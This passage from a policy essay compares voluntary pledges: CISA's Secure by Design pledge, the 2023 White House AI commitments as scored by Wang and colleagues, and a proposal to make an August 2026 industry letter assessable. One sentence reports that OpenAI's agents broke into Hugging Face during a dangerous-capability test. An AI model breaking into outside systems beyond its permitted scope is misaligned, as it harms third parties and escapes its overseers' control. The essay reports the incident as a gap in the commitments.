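The promise not to help governments attack innocent people is the easiest to test, at least in principle. The new US program that uses private companies against foreign criminals could provide a test case. If a signatory joined the program and disabled a hijacked hospital server, the promise is vague enough that the signatory could say it had only targeted criminals and the hospital could say the promise had been broken.

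### CISA's Secure by Design pledge, 2024

CISA's pledge was much more specific. The first 68 software companies signed on 8 May 2024 and accepted seven goals:

- more use of multi-factor authentication, a second check on top of a password
- fewer default passwords
- fewer flaws of the kinds that keep recurring
- more customers installing patches
- a published policy for people who report flaws
- fuller public records of each flaw
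- better evidence for customers investigating a break-in

Each company had a year from signing to show measurable progress in public.

Jack Cable, who helped run the program, said in The Record's *CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* that after six months there were 248 signatories and about 15 concrete reports. Some reports gave the share of users who had turned on multi-factor authentication or automatic updates. Cable also credited Fortinet, a maker of network security equipment, with requiring customers to receive automatic updates, which protect those who would never have gotten around to patching.

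Cable said CISA would not remove companies that failed to report, because customers would see that they had not reported. He wanted a civil-society organization to assess progress so that CISA would not be both organizer and judge. No such assessment seems to have followed. Cable left at the end of the Biden administration, and the program's two other senior advisers, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, announced their resignations in April 2025, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. About 300 companies had signed the pledge by then, according to Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025).

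CISA's undated *Secure by Design Progress Reports* page, apparently from 2025, lists only ten companies, about 3% of 300 signatories, and states that the agency "does not enforce nor verify adherence to the pledge". The share that reported progress is probably higher, since the page omits Google, whose progress Cable had praised. To find out which signatories have not reported progress, a customer has to compare the page with the list of signatories and then search each company's website. Companies kept signing, and Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026) gives a total of 367 by June 2026.

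The closest thing to a later review is CISA's August 2026 analysis of vulnerabilities across the whole software industry from fiscal years 2024 and 2025. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) summarizes the findings. Of the flaws in CISA's catalog of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, 41.5% belonged to types that have been among the 25 most dangerous nearly every year since 2019. Three of the ten most common types would have counted as "unforgivable" by a 2007 standard, meaning that the mistake was well documented and trivial to exploit.

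These figures suggest that the industry has made little progress on recurring flaws. They don't show whether the pledge failed, because the summary does not separate signatories from other companies, and attackers often use flaws in code written years earlier. CISA could compare the two groups, since public records of flaws normally name the product's maker. According to NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*, CISA presents the review as a baseline from before the use of AI to find flaws became widespread. The next review will be harder to interpret, because AI may uncover so many old flaws that the count rises even at companies whose new code is safer.

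Lord and Zabierek have since founded an independent nonprofit. *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (Zabierek and Lord, 2026) argues that the industry's incentives reward speed to market over customers' safety. A nonprofit like theirs could do the checking that CISA had planned.

### The White House commitments, 2023

Seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights (the files that make up a trained model), reward outsiders who report weaknesses, label AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can do, study risks to society, and use AI on major social problems. The White House said the companies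 were acting "immediately" but set no deadlines and created no way to monitor them.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently answered each question for each company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers (76%), and the whole team discussed the rest.

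The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored 13%.

| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Test models for dangerous abilities | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
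| Protect model weights | 23% |

The low score for model weights is worrying because a thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards or monitoring. In their abstract, Wang and colleagues report a lower average of 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero. The difference comes from Palantir, which they list among those 11 in the introduction but give full marks in the detailed results. With those marks included, the average is 23% and ten companies scored zero.

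The scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company that protected its model weights well without disclosing it would get no credit. Other scores are too high. Half of the companies make no models that produce audio or images, but most of those still got full marks for labeling. The average score for sharing information was respectable partly because all 16 companies got credit for belonging to the same government-run consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the stricter test of sharing non-public information with the government.

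A high score also doesn't mean that a company does the promised work safely. OpenAI got full marks for testing its models, yet its agents broke into Hugging Face during such a test. The researchers had checked whether companies tested for dangerous abilities, as promised, but no company had promised to keep the tests contained.

### What made a pledge produce evidence

Four features affect how much outsiders can learn from a pledge: specific goals, a date, public reports and someone independent to check them.

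| Pledge | Signatories | Specific goals | Deadline | Public reports | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Accord | 34, later more than 150 | No | None | By the group, about itself | None known |
| Secure by Design | 68, later 367 | Seven | One year from signing | Expected of every company; CISA's page lists ten | Planned, but apparently never done |
| White House | 16 | A few | None | On models, but not on the other promises | Wang and colleagues, on their own initiative |
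| August 2026 letter | More than 100 at first, later more than 200 | Three measures, for vendors only | None | None | None |

Secure by Design produced the clearest examples of change because its goals were things a company could count. The best overall picture comes from the White House commitments, because Wang and colleagues checked every company, though they first had to decide what the promises meant. They blame vague wording for many of their initial disagreements. Two careful people can read the same documents and reach opposite conclusions about whether a company met a goal such as "protect children".

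A deadline lets outsiders tell when a company has failed to keep its pledge. By mid-2025, anyone could fairly ask the first 68 Secure by Design signatories for their reports, while Tech Accord signatories could always say they were still working on their promises. But three pledges are too few to prove which feature matters most. CISA also held regular meetings where about 150 people heard how other companies had made their changes, and these may have helped as much as the deadline.

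### Would the companies have acted anyway?

Even a good report cannot show that a pledge caused the change. Snowflake, a data storage company, announced that by November 2025 it would block logins that use only a password, and CISA lists this as progress on the pledge. But in 2024 criminals had used stolen passwords to take data from many of Snowflake's customers, so the company had a strong reason to act regardless of the pledge.

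The White House results have the same problem. The first seven companies averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would want to advertise anyway. Cable claimed only that the Secure by Design pledge helped companies make gradual improvements faster than before. That is plausible, but to test it he would need to know how fast they were improving before the pledge.

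Comparing signatories with similar companies that did not sign would help show what the pledge changed. Suppose the share of customers using multi-factor authentication rises from 50% to 70% at the signatories and from 48% to 64% at the others. The signatories gained 20 points, but the others gained 16 without a pledge, so the pledge probably explains about four. Even that difference may exist only because more committed companies were more likely to sign. A company can make its report more convincing by publishing the plans it had before it signed, so that readers can see what it added or brought forward.

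### The smallest useful addition to the August letter

The August signatories did name three measures of progress for vendors. In *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire* (2026), an opinion piece for CyberScoop, Rob Smith advises customers to use them when renewing a contract. He would ask a vendor how long it typically takes to contain an attack, this year and last, and how long the slowest 5% of cases take. He would also ask how many fixes failed their first retest, and how many rural hospitals have enrolled in the vendor's program and at what price.

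These are good questions, and a bank with a large contract could insist on answers. A small hospital has less bargaining power, and answers given in contract negotiations usually stay private. Smith also treats the measures as commitments, but the signatories only recommended them.

The letter would be assessable if each signatory published one measure, its current figure, the figure it aims to reach by 27 August 2027, and who can confirm the result. For example, a bank that typically takes 40 days to fix a flaw that attackers are using might promise to cut that to ten. A security vendor might promise that 200 small utilities will stop a realistic test attack, up from 50. OpenAI already publishes the list of signatories and could print these figures beside each name.

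Setting different figures for different companies would also follow one of Wang and colleagues' main recommendations, to fit commitments to what each company does. They found that the White House had asked companies that hardly develop models to protect model weights. Some signatories would choose an easy target, but if they also published their current figures, readers could see if a company promising to reach 200 utilities had already reached 190. A company worried about revealing a weakness to attackers could publish a range and let an auditor confirm the exact number.

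Checking need not be expensive, even with the more than 200 signatories Smith reported by 1 September. If 40 of 200 reported false figures, an auditor who checked 15 at random would have about a 97% chance of catching at least one. Since no signatory would know in advance whether it would be picked, all of them would have a reason to report honestly.

CISA's pledge set seven goals and a one-year deadline, and 248 companies signed it within six months of its launch. Specific terms therefore do not deter every company, though some organizations would probably refuse to sign on these terms.
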